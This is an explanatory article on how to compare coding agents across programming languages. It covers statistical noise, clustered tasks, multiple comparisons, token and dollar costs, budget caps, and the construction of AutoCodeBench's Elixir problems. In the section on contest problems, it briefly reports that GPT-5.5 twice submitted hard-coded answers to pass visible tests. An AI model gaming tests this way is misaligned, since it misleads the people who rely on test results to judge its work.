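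The gap between two models can also vary by language without the ranking reversing. In Li and colleagues' SWE-agent tests, the gap between Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-v3.1 was 30 points more favorable to Claude on the Go tasks than on the Java tasks. This interaction has a margin of error of about 21 points, so the gap probably does differ between the two sets of tasks. But Claude trailed by 11 points in Java, with a margin of error of 14 points, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek is better on the Java tasks. This example also stood out among many possible pairs of models and languages, which makes it weaker evidence than the margins suggest.

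Even a statistically solid interaction may come from the tasks rather than the language. *The Recall Trap* (2026) compared two ways of choosing which code to show a model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice made a difference of 7.6 points on SWE-bench Verified (p = 0.0003), but 1.3 points in the opposite direction on the Python tasks of SWE-PolyBench. Both sets are in Python, but if one had been in Java, the result would have looked like an effect of language.

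### Running the same agent again

An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one configuration five times on 32 test cases. Of these, 15 passed every time, 1 failed every time, and 16 passed on some runs and failed on others.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much whole benchmark scores vary between runs. They ran three models in two harnesses, at two settings each, ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration, and the standard deviation was typically about 1.5 points. If results on tasks in other languages vary as much, the standard deviation would be about 5 points for a set of 43 tasks and 10 points for a set of 12.

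Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick its most likely next token, did not remove the variation. The LeetCode author used this setting for three of his five models. A temperature of zero can also change what a benchmark measures. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, one model's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at that setting. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

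Repeating runs is a better way to tell a real difference from chance. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues found it takes about nine runs to detect a two-point improvement and about 36 to detect a one-point improvement, since halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. These figures apply to differences on the same 500 tasks, not to how the agent would do on other tasks.

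*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, the score on the wider population of similar questions. Enough runs can make an estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as needed, but an estimate of generalised accuracy still depends on which tasks happened to be chosen. A claim about how well a model writes Go concerns generalised accuracy.

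Bjarnason and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much repeated runs can help. Devstral 2 solved 63.5% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The score from a single run has a standard error of about 2.2 points as an estimate of performance on similar tasks. Unlimited runs of the same tasks would reduce it only to about 1.9.

Three runs on each of 60 tasks give less information than one run on each of 180 tasks, because an agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Badertdinov and colleagues report that GLM-4.7 solved 17.2% of 60 Go tasks, with a standard error of 4.4 points. Counting each of the three runs per task as a separate task would have given 2.8 points. The usual solution is to average the runs for each task and compare the averages. McNemar's test doesn't apply to these averages because it requires pass-or-fail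 results. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the size and direction of the differences.

Some benchmarks run each task several times and count it as solved if any attempt passes, which raises scores considerably. On *Longtail-SWE*, Qwen 3.8 27B passed 43.8% of tasks with one attempt and 73.3% with ten. A ten-attempt score for one language therefore can't be compared with a single-attempt score for another.

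### Tasks from the same project

Tasks from one project tend to succeed or fail together, since they share a build system, a test framework and a style of code. Forty tasks from one project therefore carry less information than 40 from different projects. For groups of equal size, the following formula gives the loss:

effective number of tasks = N / (1 + (g − 1) × r)

Here g is the number of tasks per project and r is the correlation between results within a project. With a correlation of 0.2, 42 Go tasks from six projects, seven from each, give about as much information as 19 independent tasks. The margin of error on a 50% score grows from 15 points to 22.

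Miller gives a more general method, clustered standard errors, which estimates the correlation from the results themselves. On MGSM, a set of mathematics problems translated into several human languages, the clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one. Likewise, a hundred coding problems, each posed in 12 programming languages, give 1,200 results, but their average is not as precise as one from 1,200 separate problems.

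Resampling is another way to estimate the uncertainty in a gap. A program draws tasks at random from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the gap. It does this thousands of times, and the spread of the recalculated gaps shows the uncertainty. For this to work, the program must draw whole groups of related results. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) draws matched pairs of tasks together with all their runs. *The Recall Trap* had 617 comparisons from two models but only 341 different tasks, so it drew tasks and kept both models' results for each. A comparison of native tasks should draw whole projects. If one project supplies nearly all the tasks, as GitHub's command-line tool does for Go in Multi-SWE-bench, no method can estimate how the agent would do on other Go projects.

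### Many comparisons at once

Nine languages make 36 pairs. If an agent were equally good in all nine, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce 1.8 significant gaps on average. The LeetCode comparison has 15 gaps, five models times three languages. If they were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive would be 54%.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient, since it only aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps below 5%. Using the unpaired test with each model's own pass rates, the 15 LeetCode gaps come out as follows:

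| Rule | Significant gaps |
|---|---|
| No correction | Six: four in Elixir, GPT-5 mini in Rust, Gemini 3 Flash in Java |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | Four: three in Elixir, GPT-5 mini in Rust |
| Holm | Three, all in Elixir |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's 15-point Elixir gap, significant in the article, fails both corrections. The three largest Elixir gaps pass easily under any rule.

Picking out the largest gap after seeing the results amounts to comparing all the gaps, even if only one is tested. *SWE-Trail* (2026), which trains models on recorded agent runs, compared two versions of its method on SWE-bench Multilingual. The change in score ranged from −1 to +12 points across nine languages, with the largest gain in C, although only three of the 300 issues used to collect the runs were in C. That gain was measured on 30 tasks and picked out as the largest of nine changes, so it is probably partly due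 to luck, and it would be premature to explain why the method suits C. *SWE-Trail* calls its breakdown by language descriptive. *The Recall Trap* avoided this problem by fixing its multilingual test before collecting the data, and reported that the test did not support the effect in other languages.

### Averaging by task or by language

SWE-bench Multilingual's overall score gives every task equal weight, so Ruby, with 44 tasks, counts nearly four times as much as C++, with 12. Giving every language equal weight corrects this, but each C++ task then counts nearly four times as much as a Ruby task, so luck on the few C++ tasks affects the overall score more. For a typical score of 65%, the standard error rises from about 2.8 points to 3.1.

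That is a small loss, but it can be much larger when some languages have far fewer tasks than others. Lolbench has eight languages and two C# tasks, so solving one more C# task would raise a model's average by one point if every task counts equally and by more than six points if every language does. Researchers should choose the weights before seeing the scores, because the choice can change which model scores higher.

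### One model for all the results

A mixed-effects model can handle most of these complications together. It extends the formula for shared tasks to several models:

log-odds of success = a(m) + b(l) + c(m, l) − d(t) + f(t, l)

- a(m) is the ability of model m.
- b(l) is the effect of language l, relative to a reference language such as Python.
- c(m, l) is the interaction, or how much better or worse model m does in language l than its general ability and the language effect would predict.

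As before, d(t) is a task's difficulty, which gives it its own baseline, and f(t, l) is how well it suits the language.

The model estimates a, b and c directly. For d and f, it assumes normal distributions and estimates their spread, which treats the tasks as a sample from a larger population. Leaving out f would make ten runs of one task in Rust look like ten independent pieces of evidence about Rust. A further term for each project would account for similarities among tasks from the same project.

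*MultiPL-E* used mixed-effects models for its function-writing tests in 2022. On the HumanEval problems, the scores of OpenAI's Codex model of that time differed significantly between Python and all but four of the other languages. Codex scored 2.3 points higher in JavaScript than in Python, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.43). *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* used the same approach to compare token use.

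The log-odds scale affects what counts as an interaction between model and language. Suppose one model falls from 90% in Python to 80% in Rust, and another falls from 60% to 40%. The second loses twice as many points, but the odds of success fall by the same factor, 2.25, for both. The interaction would therefore be zero in the mixed-effects model, but ten points if you subtract pass rates. If the two models swap ranks between languages, there is an interaction on both scales.

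Very low scores also make differences between languages hard to estimate. In *MultiPL-E*, one language model did so badly in Ruby that the statistical model could not reliably estimate the gap between its Ruby and Python scores. On native tasks, a mixed-effects model still can't separate the effect of a language from the difficulty of its tasks, so the confidence interval it gives for a language effect doesn't account for the possibility that the Go tasks were harder.

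## Comparing cost, tokens and verbosity across languages

An agent can solve the same share of tasks in two languages but cost a third more to run in one of them. A higher cost can also lower the pass rate, because most benchmarks cap what an agent may spend on a task.

### Why some languages take more tokens

Providers charge by the token. A tokenizer splits text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while a rare symbol can take several.

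The same program needs more text in some languages because of their syntax. Java, unlike Python, requires a class and a `main` method around even a two-line program, and usually a type in front of each new variable. Layout also adds tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removed the indentation, line breaks and optional spaces from a short Java class that prints a greeting and a sum, which reduced it from 60 tokens to 47 with GPT-4o's tokenizer. Across large samples of public code, the same change saved 14.7% of the tokens in Java and 13.2% in C# and C++, but only 4.0% in Python, where indentation is part of the syntax.

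The count also depends on the tokenizer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, that model's new tokenizer produces 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before for the same text, depending on the type of content. Willison, in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, measured a factor of 1.46 on one long prompt. Token counts are therefore comparable between languages for one model, but not between models with different tokenizers.

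### Short programs and long bills

In *Which programming languages are most token efficient*, Alderson compared solutions from Rosetta Code, where volunteers solve the same small tasks in hundreds of languages. He had Claude Code find the tasks with solutions in all of 19 popular languages and count each solution's tokens with a copy of GPT-4's tokenizer. C took 2.6 times as many tokens as Clojure, the most compact of the 19 at 109 tokens on average. Solutions in dynamically typed languages were generally short, but so were those in Haskell and F#, whose compilers infer most types. J, which Alderson added later, averaged about 70 tokens. APL, famous for its brevity, needed 110 on a smaller set of tasks because the tokenizer splits many of its special symbols into several tokens.

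Alderson warns that his comparison is not a scientific study. He suggests that a compact language would let an agent work longer before it fills its context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. That is reasonable for code the agent has to read, but the comparison is much weaker evidence about the cost of a task, because people wrote these programs and an agent produces far more text than the file it submits. Alderson's post was one of the comparisons that prompted Luu to run the zstd and Pandoc experiments, where J's advantage disappeared.

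### One hundred problems in four languages

In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha measured whole agent runs. They gave Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6, GLM, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 100 contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, for 2,000 trajectories in all. OCaml is a statically typed functional language with less public code than the other three. Each trajectory ran in a simple command-line harness with a limit of 40 turns and 600 seconds.

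The agent could see every test and had a script to run them. The prompt told it to submit as soon as the script reported success, so any work after that wasted tokens. The team found only two solutions with a hard-coded answer, both by GPT-5.5 on the same problem.

Accuracy changed little with the language, except for Gemma, which reached a passing solution at some point in 84% of its Python runs and 62% of its OCaml runs. From Python to OCaml, Qwen's rate fell from 84% to 77%, GPT-5.5's fell from 100% to 97%, and Sonnet's rose from 92% to 95%. These rates apparently leave out runs that timed out before recording any output. GLM's published rates are 97% to 100%, but only 75 to 77 of its 100 runs in each language reached a passing solution.

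Cost varied more. On the same problem, OCaml took between 1.28 and 1.69 times as many output tokens as Python, depending on the model. The estimates come from a mixed-effects model of the logarithm of output tokens. For the two proprietary models, the ratios to Python, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.43) | 1.36 (1.24 to 1.49) | 1.30 (1.19 to 1.43) |
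| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.18 (1.08 to 1.28) | 1.16 (1.07 to 1.26) | 1.28 (1.18 to 1.39) |

All six intervals lie above 1, so the extra cost is unlikely to be due to chance. But OCaml does not stand out, because GPT-5.5's extra cost was just as high on Java, one of the languages with the most public code.

The results were less even across the three open-weight models. The median Java run used 4% more output tokens than the median Python run for Gemma, 5% more for GLM and 19% more for Qwen. The 4% and 5% differences are too small to rely on, given how much single runs varied. The median Rust run used 35% more output tokens than the median Python run for Gemma, 43% more for Qwen and 95% more for GLM.

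### Where the extra tokens went

Longer source code explains almost none of the OCaml penalty. For the three open-weight models, Wu, Anderson and Guha compared the length of the final file with everything the agent wrote during the run. The figures are medians, and the last row is the median across runs of the final file's share of that output.

| Measure | Python | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|---|
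| Output tokens in whole run | 2,548 | 2,972 | 4,300 | 6,706 |
| Tokens in final file | 190 | 276 | 303 | 272 |
| Final file's share | 5.8% | 8.4% | 7.3% | 4.5% |

The typical OCaml file is 82 tokens longer than the typical Python file, but the typical OCaml run is about 4,200 tokens longer. An estimate of token use based on finished programs, such as those on Rosetta Code, would have ranked OCaml and Java equally.

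To see what the agents were doing, the team reran every intermediate version of each program against the tests and labelled the work between versions. Four habits account for much of the waste.

**Code that does not compile.** Of Gemma's failed OCaml versions, 92% did not compile and 8% gave wrong answers. Gemma usually kept the same algorithm and tried to fix the syntax, often repeating an earlier version exactly. On one problem it did this 14 times before it identified the error, after which the unchanged algorithm passed. In OCaml, 71% of the problems contained at least one such unproductive step, compared with 15% in Python. Stronger models had milder trouble. GPT-5.5's first version passed every test in 90 Python runs, but 27 of its OCaml runs began with a failing version.

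Rewriting programs that already pass was mostly limited to Gemma and was most common in Python. In 16 Python runs, Gemma wrote a correct program, typically in the first turn, but never saw the tests pass. It then wrote a median of 45,518 more tokens, renaming variables, adding comments and tuning for speed. This happened in 44 runs across the four languages, and in 43 of them Gemma never ran the test script.

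Models sometimes plan in comments. Qwen submitted one 35-line Java solution with 3,439 lines of comments in which it had worked out the problem. Sonnet once worked through a problem in a 700-line Python scratch file before writing the Rust answer.

**Prototyping in Python.** Agents often solved a problem in Python first and then translated the solution. Sonnet spent 23 turns on Python scripts for one OCaml problem, then wrote an OCaml program that passed all 42 tests on the first attempt. GPT-5.5 ran Python on 27% of the OCaml problems, 19% of the Rust problems and 18% of the Java problems. So part of the measured OCaml cost is the cost of writing Python, and the total would change if the container had no Python interpreter.

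Only the first habit is clearly a weakness in the target language. The study covers short contest problems in one harness, and an agent editing a large Rust project may waste tokens in different ways.

### How a budget turns verbosity into failure

Benchmarks cap the money, turns or time an agent can use. An agent that needs more tokens, turns or minutes in one language is more likely to reach the limit in that language, and the benchmark then records a failure.

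Suppose an agent can solve all of 100 shared tasks in both Python and Java if it has enough tokens. In Python, 40 tasks need 4,000 output tokens each, 30 need 7,000, 20 need 9,000 and 10 need 15,000. In Java, every task needs 1.3 times as many, which is GPT-5.5's ratio above. The pass rates then depend on the cap:

| Cap on output tokens | Python | Java | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
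| 8,000 | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| 12,000 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 20,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The agent is equally able in both languages, but at a cap of 8,000 tokens it scores 30 points lower in Java, which someone could mistake for a difference in ability. The gap appears only at caps between the token counts the two languages need. Raising the cap from 6,000 to 8,000 widens the gap, so a single rerun with a slightly larger budget would not reveal the cause.

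On the contest problems, the turn and time limits distorted the comparison between languages for two of the five models. In 100 runs per language, Gemma ran out of turns 22 times in OCaml and never in Python, and it timed out 29 times in OCaml and 18 times in Python. Qwen ran out of turns in 11 OCaml runs and in no other runs. The other three models hardly ever hit the turn limit, and their timeouts barely varied with language, so the limits had almost no effect on their comparisons. More turns would probably not have saved all of Gemma's runs, because it often repeated a version that had already failed.

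Reporting the runs that hit a limit separately for each language, as with timeouts, exposes the problem. A better check is to set one generous limit and record how many tokens, turns and seconds each run had used when its code first passed. The same runs then give an approximate pass rate for any smaller limit. The rate is approximate because an agent that knows its remaining budget may work differently when the budget is small.

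Token caps are also a problem when comparing several models. A 10,000-token cap allows less code for Claude Opus 4.7 than for Opus 4.6 because Opus 4.7 uses a new tokenizer.

### From tokens to money

Wu, Anderson and Guha count output tokens because providers can cache the conversation so far, storing it and charging little to read it again. This approximates cost well on short problems but can be badly wrong on work in real projects. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In their analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest part of the cost in every phase of the work.

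The reason is that the harness sends the whole history again at every turn. If each turn adds k tokens, a run of n turns re-reads k × n(n − 1)/2 tokens in total, so the re-reading grows with the square of the number of turns. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 400. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens and $1 per million cached input tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives $40 and $0.20. Leaving out the charge for reading new text the first time, the costs are:

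| Turns | Tokens re-read | Astra: re-reading | Astra: writing | Fable 5.2: re-reading | Fable 5.2: writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90,000 | $0.09 | $0.20 | $0.02 | $0.16 |
| 50 | 2,450,000 | $2.45 | $1.00 | $0.49 | $0.80 |

With five times as many turns, the agent writes five times as much and re-reads 27 times as much. If a language causes a few extra failed builds late in a long run, they therefore add more to the cost than the price of their output tokens. Alderson's counts matter most for re-reading. If an existing Java project fills the history with 30% more tokens than an equivalent Python project, re-reading it costs 30% more, however little the agent writes.

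Dollar costs also vary between identical runs. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on a task cost, on average, about twice as much as the cheapest, and some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others. Correcting for task difficulty helps less with cost than with pass rates, because human difficulty ratings only weakly predicted token use. Of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. Sets of native tasks with the same mix of difficulty can therefore still differ in cost for reasons unrelated to language.

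### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In which language does this model have to write more? | Output tokens | Ignores re-reading; not comparable between models |
| What will the work cost? | Money, at current prices with caching | Goes out of date when prices change |
| How long will someone wait? | Time from start to finish | Depends on servers and hardware as well as the model |
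| What does a correct result cost? | Total cost, failures included, divided by tasks solved | Needs a reliable way to recognise a correct result |

Reported costs go out of date quickly. Fable 5.2, for example, costs 20% less than Fable 5.1 did for both input and output. Applying a fixed price to every model avoids this problem, but the result is a weighted token count, not the amount anyone paid. The costs that Acher and Jézéquel report for their chess engines are of this kind.

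The last measure has a formal version. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of one correct solution as

v = C / R

If an attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability R, a correct solution costs C/R on average, assuming attempts are independent. At $0.50 per attempt and an 80% pass rate, a correct solution costs about $0.63. At $0.40 per attempt and a 50% pass rate, it costs $0.80, even though each attempt is cheaper. Real attempts are not independent, and retrying doesn't help when a task is beyond the agent's ability. In Endoh's experiment, nearly every run passed, so correcting for failures makes almost no difference.

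Including failed runs in cost comparisons usually matters because they cost more than successful ones. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which had agents attempt a single software task, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. On *AutoformBench* (2026), a set of advanced mathematics tasks in the proof language Lean, failed runs accounted for 61.8% of the $125,606 evaluation cost.

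*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* leaves failures out of its cost figures and reports completion separately, because an unfinished job has no cost per job. Leaving out failures can bias a comparison of languages. If an agent fails the hard tasks in Java but solves them in Python, the Java figure covers only the easy tasks, and Java looks cheap. Restricting the comparison to tasks that the agent solved in both languages removes this bias.

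The contest problems show how far the choice of measure can change the answer. These are the output tokens per solved problem, with failed runs included:

| Model | Python | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 31,768 | 23,928 | 29,190 | 45,390 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 22,451 | 26,832 | 22,065 | 27,331 |
| GLM | 1,979 | 2,511 | 3,217 | 3,251 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,998 | 2,150 | 2,630 | 2,181 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,099 | 4,795 | 4,534 | 5,648 |

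By this measure, Python is Sonnet's most expensive language, although Sonnet used significantly fewer tokens in Python when the comparison went problem by problem. Both results are correct. The ratios describe a typical problem and use logarithms, so a few very long runs hardly affect them, while the totals include those runs in full. Sonnet's median Python run took 1,348 output tokens, but its mean was 5,630. The ratios are more useful for predicting how languages will compare on the next small task, and the totals are more useful for budgeting a thousand tasks. With 100 problems per language, though, a few runaway attempts can decide the order of the totals, so they are much less certain than the ratios.

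Accounting for reliability can also reorder models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, at $0.127, but ranked third on total cost divided by the number of tasks solved in all 20 attempts. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth on the first measure and second on the stricter one. A team whose agents work unattended in several languages has reason to prefer the stricter measure, since it may not notice which attempt went wrong.

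## Reading a published ranking by language

Most readers meet these comparisons as a finished chart. Six questions, asked in this order, show what a chart is good for:

1. What does it compare? It may rank models within one language, languages for one model, or whole setups of model and harness.
2. On which tasks? A comparison between languages needs the same tasks, or equally hard ones, in each.
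3. With what harness? A model that gives one answer without tools is doing a different job from an agent.
4. How many tasks are there per cell, meaning one model's score in one language?
5. How do failures count? A program that crashes can score zero or drop out of the average.
6. Who made it, and what do they sell or promote?

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because an early answer can make a later question irrelevant. The Kotlin website, for example, ranks agents on Kotlin tasks only, so it doesn't matter whether those tasks are harder than Python tasks. The ranking also doesn't show whether Kotlin suits agents better than Java.

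In November 2026, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 came first at 75.3%, and Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 came seventh at 68.0%, for about a quarter of the cost per task. Each of the top seven scores matches a whole number of passes out of 300. If those are 300 separate tasks, the margin of error on the gap between two setups is about seven points without pairing results by task, so the top seven are hard to tell apart. If they are repeated runs of fewer tasks, the margin is wider.

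JetBrains, the company behind Kotlin, also makes Junie, the agent in fifth place, so it has a direct interest in the order of the ranking. More often, a language's backers have an interest in the language itself. *Agents on Rails* (2026), which the Rails Foundation commissioned from the consultancy Evil Martians, ranks agents on projects that use the web framework Ruby on Rails. The foundation gains little if one agent beats another, but it would gain if readers took high scores as a reason to choose Rails. The ranking can't support that conclusion because it covers only Rails projects.

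### Gert Labs and the programs that never ran

Gert Labs has models write programs that play games and reports the results by model and by language. In a few of its hundreds of types of game and simulation, such as one about hostile customers, the model makes each decision itself and writes no code, so those results don't measure programming.

Games suit a comparison of languages because their rules don't depend on the language, but each language still needs the same mix of games and models. Gert Labs tests models both on a single answer and as agents with tools. According to its maker, Chinese models tend to rank low on their first answer and improve a great deal with tools, while Gemini models show the opposite pattern. A chart that combines both tests therefore hides this difference, which matters to anyone choosing a coding agent.

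In May 2026 a reader noticed that Python ranked above Rust and Java on one of the site's charts and far lower on another. The maker explained that the first chart shows the success rate, which is the share of programs that played without failing. Failures include programs that don't compile, break the rules of the game or violate the sandbox. The second chart shows the average percentile, which compares only the programs that did not fail.

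These invented numbers show how the two measures can disagree:

| | Python | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Programs submitted | 100 | 100 |
| Programs that ran | 90 | 60 |
| Average score of those that ran | 50 | 60 |
| Average score with failures as zero | 45 | 36 |

C++ leads by ten points among the programs that ran and trails by nine when failures count as zero. Scoring failures as zero is also a choice. If a failed program is worth 30 points to the user, perhaps because it is easy to repair, the two languages tie at 48.

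The better measure depends on what happens after a failure. If failures are random, a user who asks again until a program runs will average 50 in Python, after about 1.1 attempts, and 60 in C++, after about 1.7. An agent that works unattended and submits once will average 45 in Python and 36 in C++.

Failures probably aren't random, which affects the site's finding that compiled languages do better. A C++ or Rust program that doesn't compile lowers the success rate but not the percentile, while a Python program with a similar mistake can still enter the game and lower the percentile. The maker described the percentile chart as a measure of how good the models' ideas were once the code worked. The chart also reflects how many bad programs in each language were included in the comparison, and perhaps how fast the programs run.

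The same problem affects the order of models. In the site's Python ranking, Qwen 3.6 27B, a fairly small model, came first. Its success rate for single answers in Python was about 25%, but its average percentile was almost 100. If failures counted as zero, its score would be about 25. Another reader suspected that it had memorised a few common games, since it produces nearly the same snake game every time.

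Gert Labs lets readers filter its ranking by model and language, but its maker warned that each filter shrinks the sample. One reader found Mistral Medium 3.5 ahead of GPT-5.5 in Java and C++, about level in Rust, and behind in Go, JavaScript, Python and TypeScript. The reader concluded that the best model depends on the language. The maker doubted that Mistral was better in any language and thought GPT-5.5 had probably produced a few poor programs by chance.

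The margin of error grows quickly as a ranking is split into smaller groups. Suppose two models each have 840 scored programs, divided equally among seven languages, with percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. The margin of error on the gap between them is roughly three points overall, seven points within one language (120 programs per model), and ten points for agent runs in that language (60 per model). The site also collects samples for the strongest models first, so weaker models are likely to have the fewest samples in each group.

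### Elixir in three rankings

Elixir is a functional language that runs on Erlang's virtual machine. It does very well in one published comparison and badly in two others, so it is a good test of the six questions.

*AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu et al., 2025), a benchmark from Tencent, tested more than 30 models on 3,920 problems in 20 languages. Of the Elixir problems, 97.5% were solved by at least one model, the highest share for any language, and most models scored highest in that language. But in the LeetCode test on HackerNoon, four of the five models scored 15 to 43 points lower in Elixir than in Python. When Endoh tried Elixir on the small Git task, Claude Code took 167 seconds in one run and 392 in the other, while two Ruby runs took about 80 seconds each.

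| Ranking | Elixir compared with | Result for Elixir | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeBench | Python | 80.3% against 40.3% (Claude Opus 4) | About 200 in each language, all different |
| LeetCode | Python | 35% against 50% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | The same 100 in both languages |
| Endoh's trial | Ruby | 3.5 times the time, 2.5 times the cost (Claude Opus 4.6) | One task, two runs |

Rankings that seem to contradict each other can both be right if they measure different things. When a reader asked Endoh why Elixir was missing from his main results, another replied that, according to AutoCodeBench, Elixir should be the best language. But AutoCodeBench scores a single answer to a short problem, while Endoh measured the time and cost of an agent building a program.

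Endoh's trial is the weakest of the three. One of its two Elixir runs took more than twice as long as the other, so their average means little. The task may also suit Elixir badly. Endoh's specification included an invented hash function, and hash functions usually depend on numbers that wrap around at a fixed size. Peter Marreck, a developer who commented on the post, blamed Elixir's difficulty in imitating such numbers.

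The LeetCode test is better evidence of a language gap because it uses the same problems in both languages. A broken Elixir set-up on the site can't explain the gap, since Gemini 3 Flash solved 83% in Elixir and 84% in Python. A slow set-up might explain some of it, because the test counts a program that exceeds the time limit as a failure. Many contest solutions fill in a large array one element at a time, and Elixir's ordinary data structures don't allow a program to change an element in place. A scarcity of Elixir examples could also contribute, since LeetCode has about 350 times as many published solutions in Python 3 as in Elixir.

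### How AutoCodeBench made its Elixir problems

Language models generated nearly all of AutoCodeBench. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote real code from GitHub as short, self-contained solutions and wrote test inputs for them. A sandbox ran each solution on its inputs to get the expected outputs. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a problem description to match each solution and its tests.

Chou and colleagues used this method directly for Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Shell. They did not have enough varied code for the other 14 languages, so they translated problems left over from the first six. The Elixir problems, for example, are translated from leftover Python problems, so they differ from the problems in the Python set. If a model scores 80% on one set and 40% on the other, the gap may come from the problems as well as the languages.

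The team then removed easy problems. A weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, attempted each problem ten times, and the team dropped every problem it solved all ten times, which removed 25.1% of the Python problems. A model that writes poor Elixir will fail an easy Elixir problem at least once in ten attempts, so the problem stays in. Chou and colleagues suspect that easy problems stayed in for this reason in rarer languages, which made those languages look easier for strong models.

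For example, suppose a strong model solves 90% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones in either language, and each language starts with 50 easy and 50 hard problems. The filter removes 40 easy problems in Python but only five in Elixir. The model then scores 48% in Python and 64% in Elixir, even though it is equally able in both.

The scores of weak models support the idea that the Elixir set is easy. DeepSeek-Coder-33B, which is much older than most of the others, solved 67.7% of the Elixir problems, almost as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro at 68.7%. In Python, DeepSeek-Coder-33B solved 25.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 40.3%.

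But the filter can't account for the whole 40-point gap. When the team tested it on 3,600 problems in the six original languages, removing the easy problems lowered five models' scores by 18 to 23 points. Even if the filter had removed nothing in Elixir, it would probably explain only about half of the gap. The explanation also doesn't fit every language, since C# is very common and came second for Claude Opus 4.

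Another part of the gap may come from unsolvable problems. In Python, 36.7% of the problems were not solved by any model, compared with 2.5% in Elixir. Some of these may just be hard, but six professional annotators judged about one in eight problems in the six original languages to be invalid. They did not check the Elixir problems. Without the unsolved problems, Claude Opus 4 solves 64% in Python and 82% in Elixir, and the gap falls below 20 points. This effect overlaps with that of the filter, because removing easy problems raises the share of unsolvable ones.

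AutoCodeBench also has a smaller version, Lite, which drops problems solved fewer than twice across all the models and then keeps about 1,600 of those with the fewest solutions. The change in Claude Opus 4's scores is large:

| Language | Source of the problems | Solved by any model, full set | Claude Opus 4, full set | Claude Opus 4, Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir | Translated from Python | 97.5% | 80.3% | 65.6% |
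| C# | Translated | 88.4% | 74.9% | 82.5% |
| Kotlin | Translated from Java | 89.5% | 72.5% | 71.4% |
| Java | Original | 78.7% | 55.9% | 64.8% |
| Python | Original | 63.3% | 40.3% | 56.9% |
| Rust | Translated from C++ | 61.3% | 38.7% | 67.5% |

Elixir falls from first place to ninth, and its lead over Python shrinks from 40 points to nine. With 61 Elixir problems and 65 Python problems, a nine-point gap could easily be due to chance. Elixir still comes first for o4-mini, so the weaker result for Claude doesn't hold for every model.

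Lite is no fairer as a comparison of languages because, like Aider Polyglot, it selects problems by how badly models did on them.

### Does Elixir's design explain its first place?

Elixir's creator, José Valim, has proposed reasons for the result. Valim (2026), in *Why Elixir is the best language for AI*, credits three features of the language and its community with making correct code easier to generate:

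- **Immutability.** A function can't change a value that belongs to other code, so a model can understand a piece of code without reading everything around it.
- **Documentation.** Elixir separates documentation from comments, and its test tool can run the examples in the documentation, so the examples that models learn from are likely to be correct.
- **Stability.** Elixir has stayed on version 1 since 2014, so ten-year-old code and advice still work.

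The results don't favor any one of these arguments, though each is reasonable. AutoCodeBench's problems are self-contained, so there is little surrounding code for immutability to simplify. C# and Kotlin, where programs routinely change objects in place, came second and third for Claude Opus 4, while Scala, which encourages immutable data, came eleventh. Go has been backward compatible since its first version in 2012, yet it came second to last.

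The three features should also help on LeetCode, though scarce training data or slow array code may outweigh any benefit. AutoCodeBench can't measure the size of that benefit, because its Elixir score also depends on the translation and the filter.

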